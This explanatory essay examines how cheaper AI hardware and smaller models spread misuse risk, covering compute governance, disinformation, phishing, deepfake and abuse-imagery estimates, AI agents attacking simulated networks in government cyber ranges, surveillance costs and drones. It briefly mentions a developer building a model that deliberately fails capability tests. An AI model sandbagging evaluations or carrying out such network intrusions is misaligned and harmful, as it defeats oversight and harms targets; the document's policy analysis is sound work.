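# Cheaper and faster AI hardware: which misuse risks grow, and how limits could be planned in advance

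## How cheaper computing power changes who can misuse AI

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working out how to make a weapon. Who can do it depends partly on who can afford the computing power, or compute, that AI systems need. Chips get cheaper and better methods need less calculation for the same result, so a small firm may be able to afford to build a system in a few years that only a handful of large companies can afford today, and an individual may be able to some years after that. Governments already subsidise AI hardware at home and control its export. People disagree about whether governments should also plan limits on it now, for dangers that have not yet arrived.

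### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The usual unit of this arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total work in a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Price-performance is the number of FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys.

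Two equally fast chips can differ considerably in usefulness. A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, and its memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from that memory to the circuits that calculate. When many chips share one job, the links between them also matter.

An AI model contains a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them using data until the model performs well, and inference runs the finished model to get an answer. Training takes far more computation than producing an answer. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the training data, while inference takes about two per parameter for every token the model processes. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point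 operations (FLOP). A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about five hundred years, so a developer would instead use about three thousand chips for two months.

A reply of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one of those chips can perform in less than a second. In practice the reply takes longer, because the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each new token. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 70 gigabytes. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second can therefore write around forty tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A company with millions of customers again needs a data centre, because it runs many copies of the model, but one person using it for one purpose does not. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and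 colleagues, 2024) notes that this makes it extremely hard to find out which computers are running a given model.

Making a dangerous model costs much more than running one that somebody else has made, and both prices are worth watching.

### Compute efficiency and its two effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of the first price. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of operations, *b* = *h*(*i*), and algorithms convert the operations into performance, *p* = *a*(*b*), so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Pilz and colleagues call this relation between money and performance "compute efficiency". Since both *h* and *a* improve over time, the same investment yields more performance each year, provided the developer has enough data.

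That improvement has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment achieves higher performance for everyone, including the richest actors.

The standard example is the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a test. That cost dropped from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or an average of about 3.8-fold a year.

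Better chips explain only a small part of this drop in cost. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in the price-performance of AI hardware about every two years, or a factor of 4 over the period, and a halving every nine months of the compute needed for image classification, or a factor of about 40. Together these give a 160-fold drop, close to the observed 200, though the match is rough because both rates are averages over longer periods. Even if chip prices had not changed from 2017 to 2021, the classifier would still have become about 40 times cheaper. Language models have shown a similar pattern. GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the firm Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If the vendor's claim is right, the cost fell about 3.2-fold a year.

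Pilz and colleagues trace who gains which capabilities, and when, by imagining three actors: a large investor at the leading edge, a secondary actor such as a small company, and an individual. They also imagine a "Capability X" that a model acquires once its performance passes some level. They give no budgets, so suppose for illustration that the three actors have $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 to spend. Suppose also that Capability X costs $100 million today and that this cost falls at the same rate as the classifier's.

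| Years from now | Cost of training a model with Capability X | Who can afford it | What $100 million buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | Large investor | $100 million of training |
| 3.5 | $1 million | Small company as well | $10 billion of training |
| 7 | $10,000 | Individual as well | $1 trillion of training |

The third column shows the access effect and the fourth the performance effect. By the time the small company reaches X, the large investor has moved well beyond it, perhaps to a more dangerous capability that nobody else can yet reproduce. Heim and Pilz stress in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, their own summary of the work, that the capability spreads even if the leader never shares its model, because others become able to train their own.

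For simplicity, the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from improvements, and that each actor can use only the AI models it trains itself. Relaxing the first two assumptions mostly favours the leading companies, because AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and the leaders have grown reluctant to publish their methods. Relaxing the third favours actors with fewer resources, and it matters most for misuse. If a developer releases a model's parameters for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, or if a thief copies them, other actors no longer have to pay for training. They can use the model as soon as they obtain the file, instead of waiting the seven years shown in the table, and they pay only for inference.

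A leader's advantage also gives less protection in two cases. The first is when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending now achieves almost nothing, so latecomers catch up. If a harmful task has such a ceiling, defenders cannot count on having a much better model than the attacker's. The second is when a capability needed little computing power even when first developed. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they name specialised biological tools as a likely exception.

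The equations track performance, a direct measurement such as accuracy on test images, which improves smoothly. A government would worry about capabilities, the things a person can do with an AI model, which can emerge abruptly. A forecaster may therefore be right about the cost of a given amount of training and still be surprised by what the resulting model can do.

### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

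In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the same pattern to distinguish two things a rule can target. One is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. The other is the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, whatever they can do.

A rule against AI models with a fixed capability has to cover smaller machines and more owners each year to keep working, because such models keep getting cheaper to make. A model good enough for attacking the power grid stays good enough when newer models appear, unless the grid's defences improve. In the table above, the authorities would have to watch a few large companies at the start and practically anyone with savings by year seven.

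A rule that whoever trains the most capable models must test them for dangerous abilities continues to apply to a small number of very rich organisations, because the cost of training the best model at any given time has kept rising. Toner illustrates this with export controls on chips, which cannot prevent someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement but can plausibly reduce how many actors can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a world-class cluster.

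Toner also describes a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and the degree of enrichment, keep falling. Inspectors could start with mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but Toner says AI often does. In many cases, by her estimate, a task that once needed a world-class cluster can be done on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

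Toner concludes that preventing access indefinitely is the wrong goal for misuse, and that the time before access spreads is better spent building defences. Heim and Pilz start from the same fall in costs, but allow that it may sometimes be rational for governments to "buy time", including by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Delay is more valuable when a capability is more harmful and when defences against it take longer to build.

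### Why hardware is a candidate for limits

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute the most feasible of these inputs for governments to govern.

A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a building that may cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and draw over 100 megawatts. By one estimate, the world had only about 140 such data centres in 2023. But some could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

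Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody else can use a chip while one person is using its full capacity. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can spread at almost no cost once published. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute can also be measured, because inspectors can count chips and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Lawmakers can therefore set a numerical limit on compute, which they could hardly do for a research team's talent.

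Finally, few firms make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. The American firm Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. As long as the market stays this concentrated, a rule that binds these three companies can affect nearly every advanced chip.

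These properties are strongest at industrial scale, and the access effect weakens most of them. As long as a dangerous capability requires a data centre, the data centre's owner needs planning permission and a lot of electricity. Once the capability fits on a card inside a desktop computer, aerial images can't reveal it, and excluding one buyer means tracking millions of ordinary sales. The finished model is even harder to control. Sastry and colleagues rate it low on both detectability and quantifiability. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing out of compute controls, partly to protect privacy.

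### The control dilemma

All this suggests acting early, while the hardware that matters is still in a few large buildings. But the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while people can still control a new technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

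Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time later generations could see the damage, too much else depended on cars to change them easily. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

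For AI chips, the second half of the dilemma is the reason to plan early. If a government waits until a dangerous capability runs on home computers, people will already own those computers and use them for games, design work and many other harmless purposes. Early plans go wrong because of the first half of the dilemma. A limit written for data centres will not cover a protein model that needs a thousandth of the compute, and a limit low enough to cover that model would burden many people who pose no danger.

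Collingridge's own remedy was to keep several options open and to prefer decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that someone who truly cannot predict the harm cannot tell how much flexibility to pay for. He is right about complete ignorance but, as he adds, ignorance is seldom complete. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. AI hardware seems to lie between the two. Its price is falling along trends that researchers have measured for years, but it remains hard to predict when a particular capability will arrive. It is also unclear whether the technology is at an early or a late stage. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge never said very precisely what counts as early or late,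 and AI chips already support a large industry while some of the harms people fear from them have yet to occur.

There are four broad, competing proposals for what to do beforehand. The first is to restrict access to advanced chips so that fewer dangerous actors can get them. The second is to prepare caps on computing power, and the means to halt AI development, for use if warning signs appear. The third is to strengthen society's resilience, meaning its ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks whatever tools the attacker has. The fourth is to leave hardware unrestricted and deal with harmful conduct directly. Its supporters argue that limits on general-purpose machines do more harm than they prevent.

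## Misuse that ordinary hardware already allows

A limit on chips can only prevent misuse that needs more computing power than people already own. Much online fraud, impersonation, faked sexual imagery and disinformation can be done with less. It requires convincing text, speech or pictures, which small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can produce on a good home computer. In *Small models, big threats*, a preprint from the American research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) tried to work out how little computing power such campaigns need.

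### How fast capable models are shrinking

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, ran a public leaderboard that scored open language models on the same tests. Puri downloaded the results for more than 5,000 models and averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The best average was 52%, and he set five pass marks between 30% and 50%. For each mark and date, he took the models that had passed by then and recorded the size that a quarter of them were below.

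The model size needed to reach the 35% mark fell about tenfold in a year. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic and a tenth of the memory, so what once needed 70 gigabytes now needs 7, which many laptops can hold. None of this gain comes from better chips, though laptop chips have improved as well. US export controls do not restrict the MacBooks in Puri's comparison.

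The tenfold figure should be read with some caution. Puri concedes that developers may tune their models to the tests, so a high-scoring model may not be useful. His measure also depends on what people choose to upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of small variants of one good model, the quarter-point drops even though the smallest capable model is no smaller. The 35% mark is also modest. The preprint is dated January 2026, but the latest access date in its web references is May 2025, so the year it covers probably ended around then, and small models have had time to improve since.

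### The computing behind four campaigns

The second half of the study estimates what an attacker would need to repeat four kinds of campaign using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri started from past cases to keep the scale realistic, then split each case into tasks that an AI model could do.

| Campaign | Past case | What the models have to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
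| Disinformation | Automated Twitter accounts posting about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 short posts | 15–30 days |
| Spear-phishing (deceptive emails aimed at chosen people) | Fraud against the network equipment firm Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails | 15–30 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone calls in a relative's voice asking for money | One spoken reply in a live conversation | 1–2 seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that "undressed" photographs | About 100,000 images | One to three months |

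He then ran small open models for text, images, speech and transcription on a single V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and used a profiling program to count the operations and the memory traffic that each task caused. For a whole campaign the formula is

C = (images + synthetic speech + transcription + text) / T

where each term is the total cost of all the items of that kind and T is the time available. With costs in operations, C is the speed the attacker needs. With costs in bytes moved, it is the memory bandwidth.

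The length of each email and the size of the model an attacker would choose are uncertain, so Puri ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which many times over draws each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range and computes C. He kept the middle 95% of the results, then extended that range tenfold at both ends. The extension at the top allows for work he had not counted, such as researching a victim before writing to them, and the extension at the bottom allows for more efficient software.

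One V100 would be enough for large parts of the resulting ranges, and so would one M2 Ultra, a chip Apple sells in desktop computers. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri says such a cluster would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

The Brexit case is easy to check by hand. At the most demanding settings, a model with 30 billion parameters writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each in 15 days. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 5 × 10¹¹ per second, roughly 3% of a V100's standard single-precision speed. Memory bandwidth is the tighter limit. If the chip writes one post at a time and reads the whole 60-gigabyte model for each token, it needs about 460 gigabytes per second, half of what a V100 offers. With the tenfold allowance, the job needs about five V100s, in line with Puri's result.

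The two measures leave out memory capacity. A V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, so an attacker with a 60-gigabyte model would have to compress it or split it across two or more chips. Both are common practice, so the omission hardly changes the conclusion.

### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulation counts output and assumes that it works. Puri admits that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns, and offers experiments on people as partial evidence. In two of them, participants recognised fake faces or fake voices from very small models only about 60% of the time. In another, political messages from models with 7 billion parameters were as persuasive as those from many larger models. The evidence is weaker for phishing, since the experiment he cites used Claude 3.5, a commercial model. He extends the result to small models because several have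 since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking.

A bigger gap is the work the attackers did besides writing. The Ubiquiti fraudsters stole more than $46 million, but the simulation starts with them already controlling email accounts inside the company. The Brexit operation had 13,000 Twitter accounts, and the simulation leaves out the work of creating them. A cheap chip that can generate the messages is therefore not enough to run the whole campaign. But this does little to support limits on hardware. Both operations predate modern language models, and if text was never scarce, taking away the hardware that generates it would not stop the attacker.

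Puri expects the objection that limits on compute would at least keep campaigns small. He replies that a small campaign can have a large effect, and cites the Brexit posts, which are "thought to have influenced" the vote. This example is weak support, because a campaign with as many posts might not have as much influence, and the number of posts doesn't show how many people changed their vote. His general point holds without the example, since a single convincing phone call can empty a bank account.

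### Why a lower threshold would catch ordinary work

The European Union's AI Act singles out models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and every model in the study falls below that threshold. Regulators could respond by lowering it or by extending export controls to weaker chips. To see what else such rules would catch, Puri estimated the computing used by five legitimate jobs. The table compares them with the Brexit campaign, whose figures are calculated from his settings and the two-operations rule.

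| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for a 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening email for 1,000 employees, 8 hours | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| **Writing the posts of a Brexit-sized campaign** | **10¹⁶–6 × 10¹⁷** |
| Recognising objects for one self-driving car, 4 hours | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

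Puri states that all five jobs need more computing than any of the campaigns, but his own figures contradict this for the call centre and the email filter. His email estimate also mistakenly uses 800,000 tokens, when 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would make 10 million. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10¹⁶, the low end of the Brexit range.

His conclusion requires only that harmful and harmless jobs overlap in how much computation they use, which is a weaker claim than the one he makes. They clearly do overlap. A rule strict enough to stop the Brexit posts would also block the computation one self-driving car uses to recognise objects in an afternoon. The 10¹⁸ operations in the upper estimate for the protein job would let a model of 7 billion parameters write about 70 million tokens, or around a million posts, fifteen times as many as the Brexit accounts published.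 So a threshold low enough to prevent such campaigns would first shut down a good deal of research and business.

Puri would rather have governments test what models can do, support software that detects fakes, require filters and watermarks, and make institutions harder to deceive. He acknowledges that a dishonest developer can build a model that fails a test on purpose, and that a fraudster's phone script will be hard for a filter to distinguish from a telemarketer's.

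### What victims and investigators report

If small models are this useful to criminals, records of harm should show some sign of it. For fraud, the recorded share is small. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which gathers complaints from victims of internet crime, lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, 4% of the $20.9 billion lost.

The label means that a complaint "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. It does not mean that AI caused the loss. The true figure may well be higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau allows for an undercount. But a complaint about a fraudster who merely promised profits from an "AI trading system" could also get the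 label, even if the fraudster used no AI. This possibility matters because investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, is the crime closest to Puri's phishing simulation. Puri puts losses from it at $2.9 billion in 2023 and says that the FBI named generative AI as a key driver. In 2025 losses were $3.05 billion, about 5% more. Over the same two years, total losses in the FBI figures rose by two-thirds, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. Better defences may have stopped some of the extra attacks. Still, if a lack of cheap text generation had been limiting this crime, one would expect losses to have grown faster once the technology became available.

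Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest category, still relies on human labour. It cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of it to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to do the work. The FBI's totals also do not separate crimes that used AI on a criminal's own computer from those that used AI a company provided online.

Consumer computers are enough to make synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, describes open models run on offenders' own machines as their "tool of choice" in *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts saw offenders on dark-web forums warn one another that cloud services might trace them, and some forums ban members who use those services. Because this evidence comes from watching forums, it shows what some organised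 offenders prefer, but not what share of all offenders run models on their own machines.

The Internet Watch Foundation identified 15,036 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. It found 8,029 of these in 2025, about 15% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell by about a third. The charity says new open video models released in 2025 "may also have contributed", and that its counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, well over the number for all of 2025.

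AI's causal role is clearer here than in fraud, at least for the images themselves, because they would not exist without a generative model. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or attached data indicate this, so they probably miss some. AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles, but that does not lessen the harm to the children whose likenesses offenders use.

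Some claims about AI's role in sexual extortion go beyond what the records show. Puri links a "global sextortion crisis", which the FBI declared in 2023, to generative models. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, but in the usual case the FBI describes, the offender tricks someone into sending real pictures. British children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that this count includes pictures edited without AI.

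Some offenders have very little money or skill. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes spread through more than 200 schools, universities and even the military in 2024, and teenagers made up over 80% of those arrested, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Someone who uses an online "nudifying" service does not need a fast computer, because the operator's machine generates the images. More expensive chips might raise the operator's costs, but one machine can serve many customers.

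### What faster hardware would add

Better chips would increase volume, but social media posts soon run into other limits. The chip in the earlier example, which writes forty tokens a second, could produce 65,000 posts of 75 tokens in about 34 hours. A chip ten times faster would finish in under four, but the attacker would still need thousands of accounts and an audience. Volume probably matters more in fraud that depends on weeks of friendly conversation with each victim, where a machine that keeps thousands of conversations going could replace the workers in the scam compounds. Puri grants that scale matters more in surveillance and drone attacks, where more computing directly means more harm.

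Speed makes a clearer difference to live impersonation. In Puri's voice-cloning case, the system has one or two seconds to transcribe what the victim said, write an answer and speak it. If the answer is thirty tokens long and has to be ready in one second, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 420 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which a V100 can supply. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 1,800 gigabytes a second, twice what the V100 offers. Ten old chips can divide a batch of posts between them, but they are a poor substitute for one fast chip here because they have to exchange data constantly to produce a single reply. Faster memory would therefore let a caller use a larger and perhaps more convincing model.

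Live video is even more demanding because, at 25 frames a second, the system has 40 milliseconds for each frame, although replacing only a face takes less work than generating the whole picture. Puri did not simulate video. For recorded video, the Internet Watch Foundation says that many of the images and videos it sees come from people with powerful hardware and methods that take months to master. Its analysts still find more faults in scenes with several people. Better home hardware would help people who lack computing power, but would do little to reduce the time needed to learn the methods.

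The most important gain from running a model on a private computer may be privacy. Price already deters few people from using commercial models. In early 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $120 per million tokens of output, by Puri's account, and a comparable model later cost about a fifteenth of that. Writing the 65,000 Brexit posts would have cost around $585 at first and $39 later. But the provider of a commercial model can read a customer's requests, refuse them or close the account, as OpenAI did with several accounts that attackers were using for cyberattacks. No provider can do this when the model runs on a private computer. Offenders on forums monitored by the Internet Watch Foundation already accept somewhat weaker open models in exchange for that privacy, and faster home computers would let them run larger ones.

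## Misuse that grows with the attacker's computing power

Someone who writes fraudulent emails on a home computer gains little from a second computer, but someone who wants to break into a thousand company networks or read a whole city's messages may gain a great deal from a thousand more chips. Three questions help to separate these cases: whether the attacker lacks computing power or instead lacks skill, materials or access; whether the harm keeps growing as the attacker adds more computing; and whether the same computing helps the defender as much. A limit on hardware is of little use if the attacker already has enough, and it may backfire if the defender needs the same chips.

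### Cyberattacks

An AI agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes a command, the program executes it, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. Every pass uses tokens, so the token budget determines how long the agent can work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two ways of spending a larger budget. The agent can work longer on one attempt, with room to explore and correct mistakes, or it can make several separate attempts.

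A longer attempt can make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attack, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. If it has enough tokens to notice each mistake and retry that step once, its chance of success rises to 99.75% per step and about 92% for the whole attack.

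If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Repeated attempts probably help less than this in practice, because a model that misreads a network once may well misread it the same way again.

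AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the institute and the security firm Irregular gave agents far more tokens than testers usually allow. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the agents' success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of the tasks were solved with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

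Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best models can complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours of human working time to 14. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, as in cyberattacks, where an attempted break-in gives fairly quick feedback. On a set of healthcare questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

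Those tests used short, separate puzzles. AISI also builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether agents can carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solution, in April 2026. Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

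No model finished this range on fewer than 30 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that within weeks a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

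Both ranges contained routes planted by their designers, and neither had active defences. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, and the agent, starting without a login, has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

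Two of OpenAI's models have since solved it, as AISI announced on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and cost $168. The median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These results show both effects of compute efficiency. A newer model did what an older one could not, and the price of a median run then fell by 60% from one version to the next.

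The test was easier than a real break-in in several ways. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be off limits at the start. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms, and AISI had switched off one of Windows's main protections for technical reasons. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

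Other tests also suggest that AI models still can't carry out the hardest attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware but none of the "Elite" ones. *RangeFactory* (2026), which automatically generated 1,148 test networks, found that agents from summer 2026 were much better at getting into a first machine than at moving further into the network from there.

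The price of tokens is therefore barely an obstacle for an attacker. At the price of the median Zero Energy run, a billion tokens cost about $2,300, and by AISI's estimates a week of expert work takes billions of tokens. A criminal gang can afford that, but it cannot easily get the model AISI tested, which ran without the public version's safeguards.

The gang can wait for an open-weight model of similar skill. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects one during 2027, Help Net Security reports. However, AISI warned after an earlier comparison that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps. Once such a model exists, hardware becomes important again. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, or thirteen 80-gigabyte chips. Renting them is easy, but the data centre's owner may ask who the customer is. As chips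 gain memory and models shrink, more attackers will be able to run the whole operation on their own hardware.

How much the harm grows with computing power depends on whether the attacker has one target or many. Against a single well-defended network, each improvement of the same size takes twice as many tokens as the last. An attacker who does not care which company they breach can spread the tokens over many networks, so ten times the computing power produces roughly ten times as many victims, until the easy targets run out.

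Defenders can run the same models on their own systems and repair the flaws they find. When the maker of a widely used program repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, whereas attackers who keep their discoveries to themselves have to repeat one another's work. This makes it a little too simple to conclude, as the writer Drew Breunig does (quoted in Willison, 2026), that security now depends on using more tokens to find flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. However, many small organisations cannot follow the NCSC's advice to install updates within hours.

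AI can also defend a network during an attack. In experiments described in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacking simulated networks succeeded 41–100% of the time, but only 0–55% of the time when other agents defended the networks. In one military scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. Good monitoring, which many organisations lack, mattered a great deal. When AISI ran agents against its own systems, every model found flaws worth repairing, but a basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the agents' activity. Computing power therefore helps both sides, though the defenders who benefit most are those who were already well organised.

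### Mass surveillance

In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. Labour was the main limit on that kind of surveillance, and a model that can read messages and describe pictures removes much of the need for that labour.

If each person in a city of a million sent 40 messages a day, at 25 tokens a message, they would produce a billion tokens a day. If the city also had 10,000 cameras, they would record 240,000 hours of video a day. The police would need 30,000 people a day to watch it all, with each person watching one screen for an eight-hour shift. A model that instead looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 250 tokens a frame, would process 21.6 billion tokens a day.

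The table below uses Puri's prices per million output tokens, $120 for the early GPT-4 and about $8 for the later GPT-4.1. The last column assumes that the watcher runs a 7-billion-parameter model, which needs two operations per parameter per token, on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Material | Tokens a day | Cost a year at $120 per million | Cost a year at $8 per million | Chips for a private 7-billion-parameter model |
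|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 1 billion | $44 million | $2.9 million | Less than half of one |
| Every camera | 21.6 billion | $946 million | $63 million | About nine |

At the first price, probably only a national government would pay for the cameras, though a rich city could consider paying to read the messages. At the second, a large police force could afford the cameras, and a mid-sized company could afford to read the messages of a million customers. Nine data-centre chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so a small town or a large property owner could afford the cameras.

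These are rough upper estimates for the commercial models, because providers charge less for tokens that a model reads than for tokens it writes, and most surveillance is reading. The early price for the cameras is hypothetical, because ordinary customers could not yet send pictures to GPT-4. Police forces have long recognised faces and number plates with specialised programs, which need far less computing. A general model can also answer a new question, such as who seems to be organising a strike, without anyone writing a new program.

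The model's errors reduce how much labour it saves. If it wrongly flags one message in a thousand, it produces 40,000 false alarms a day in this city. A government that cares about accuracy would still need a large staff to check them, though one that mainly wants to frighten people might skip the checks.

An outsider faces a different obstacle, which is getting access to other people's cameras and messages. Governments, telephone companies and the owners of large platforms have that access, but most stalkers and gangs do not. Cheaper chips therefore add most to the power of institutions that already hold the data, and do little for the people being watched. Those people's best protection is end-to-end encryption, which any phone can run and which allows only the sender and recipient to read a message, but it does not stop street cameras from identifying them.

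### Drones

A small attack drone usually depends on a radio link to its pilot, which the defender can jam. An onboard chip reduces that dependence. A modest chip can keep the camera on a target the pilot has already chosen, so the drone can complete the last few hundred metres alone. A faster one can steer by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, or search for targets itself.

Weight and power consumption limit which chips a drone can carry. A large data-centre GPU can draw 700 watts, more than many small quadcopters use to hover, so the most relevant progress for drones is in operations per watt. Processing speed also matters, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second. If its chip analyses five frames a second, the drone travels more than five metres between frames. At fifty frames a second, it travels about half a metre.

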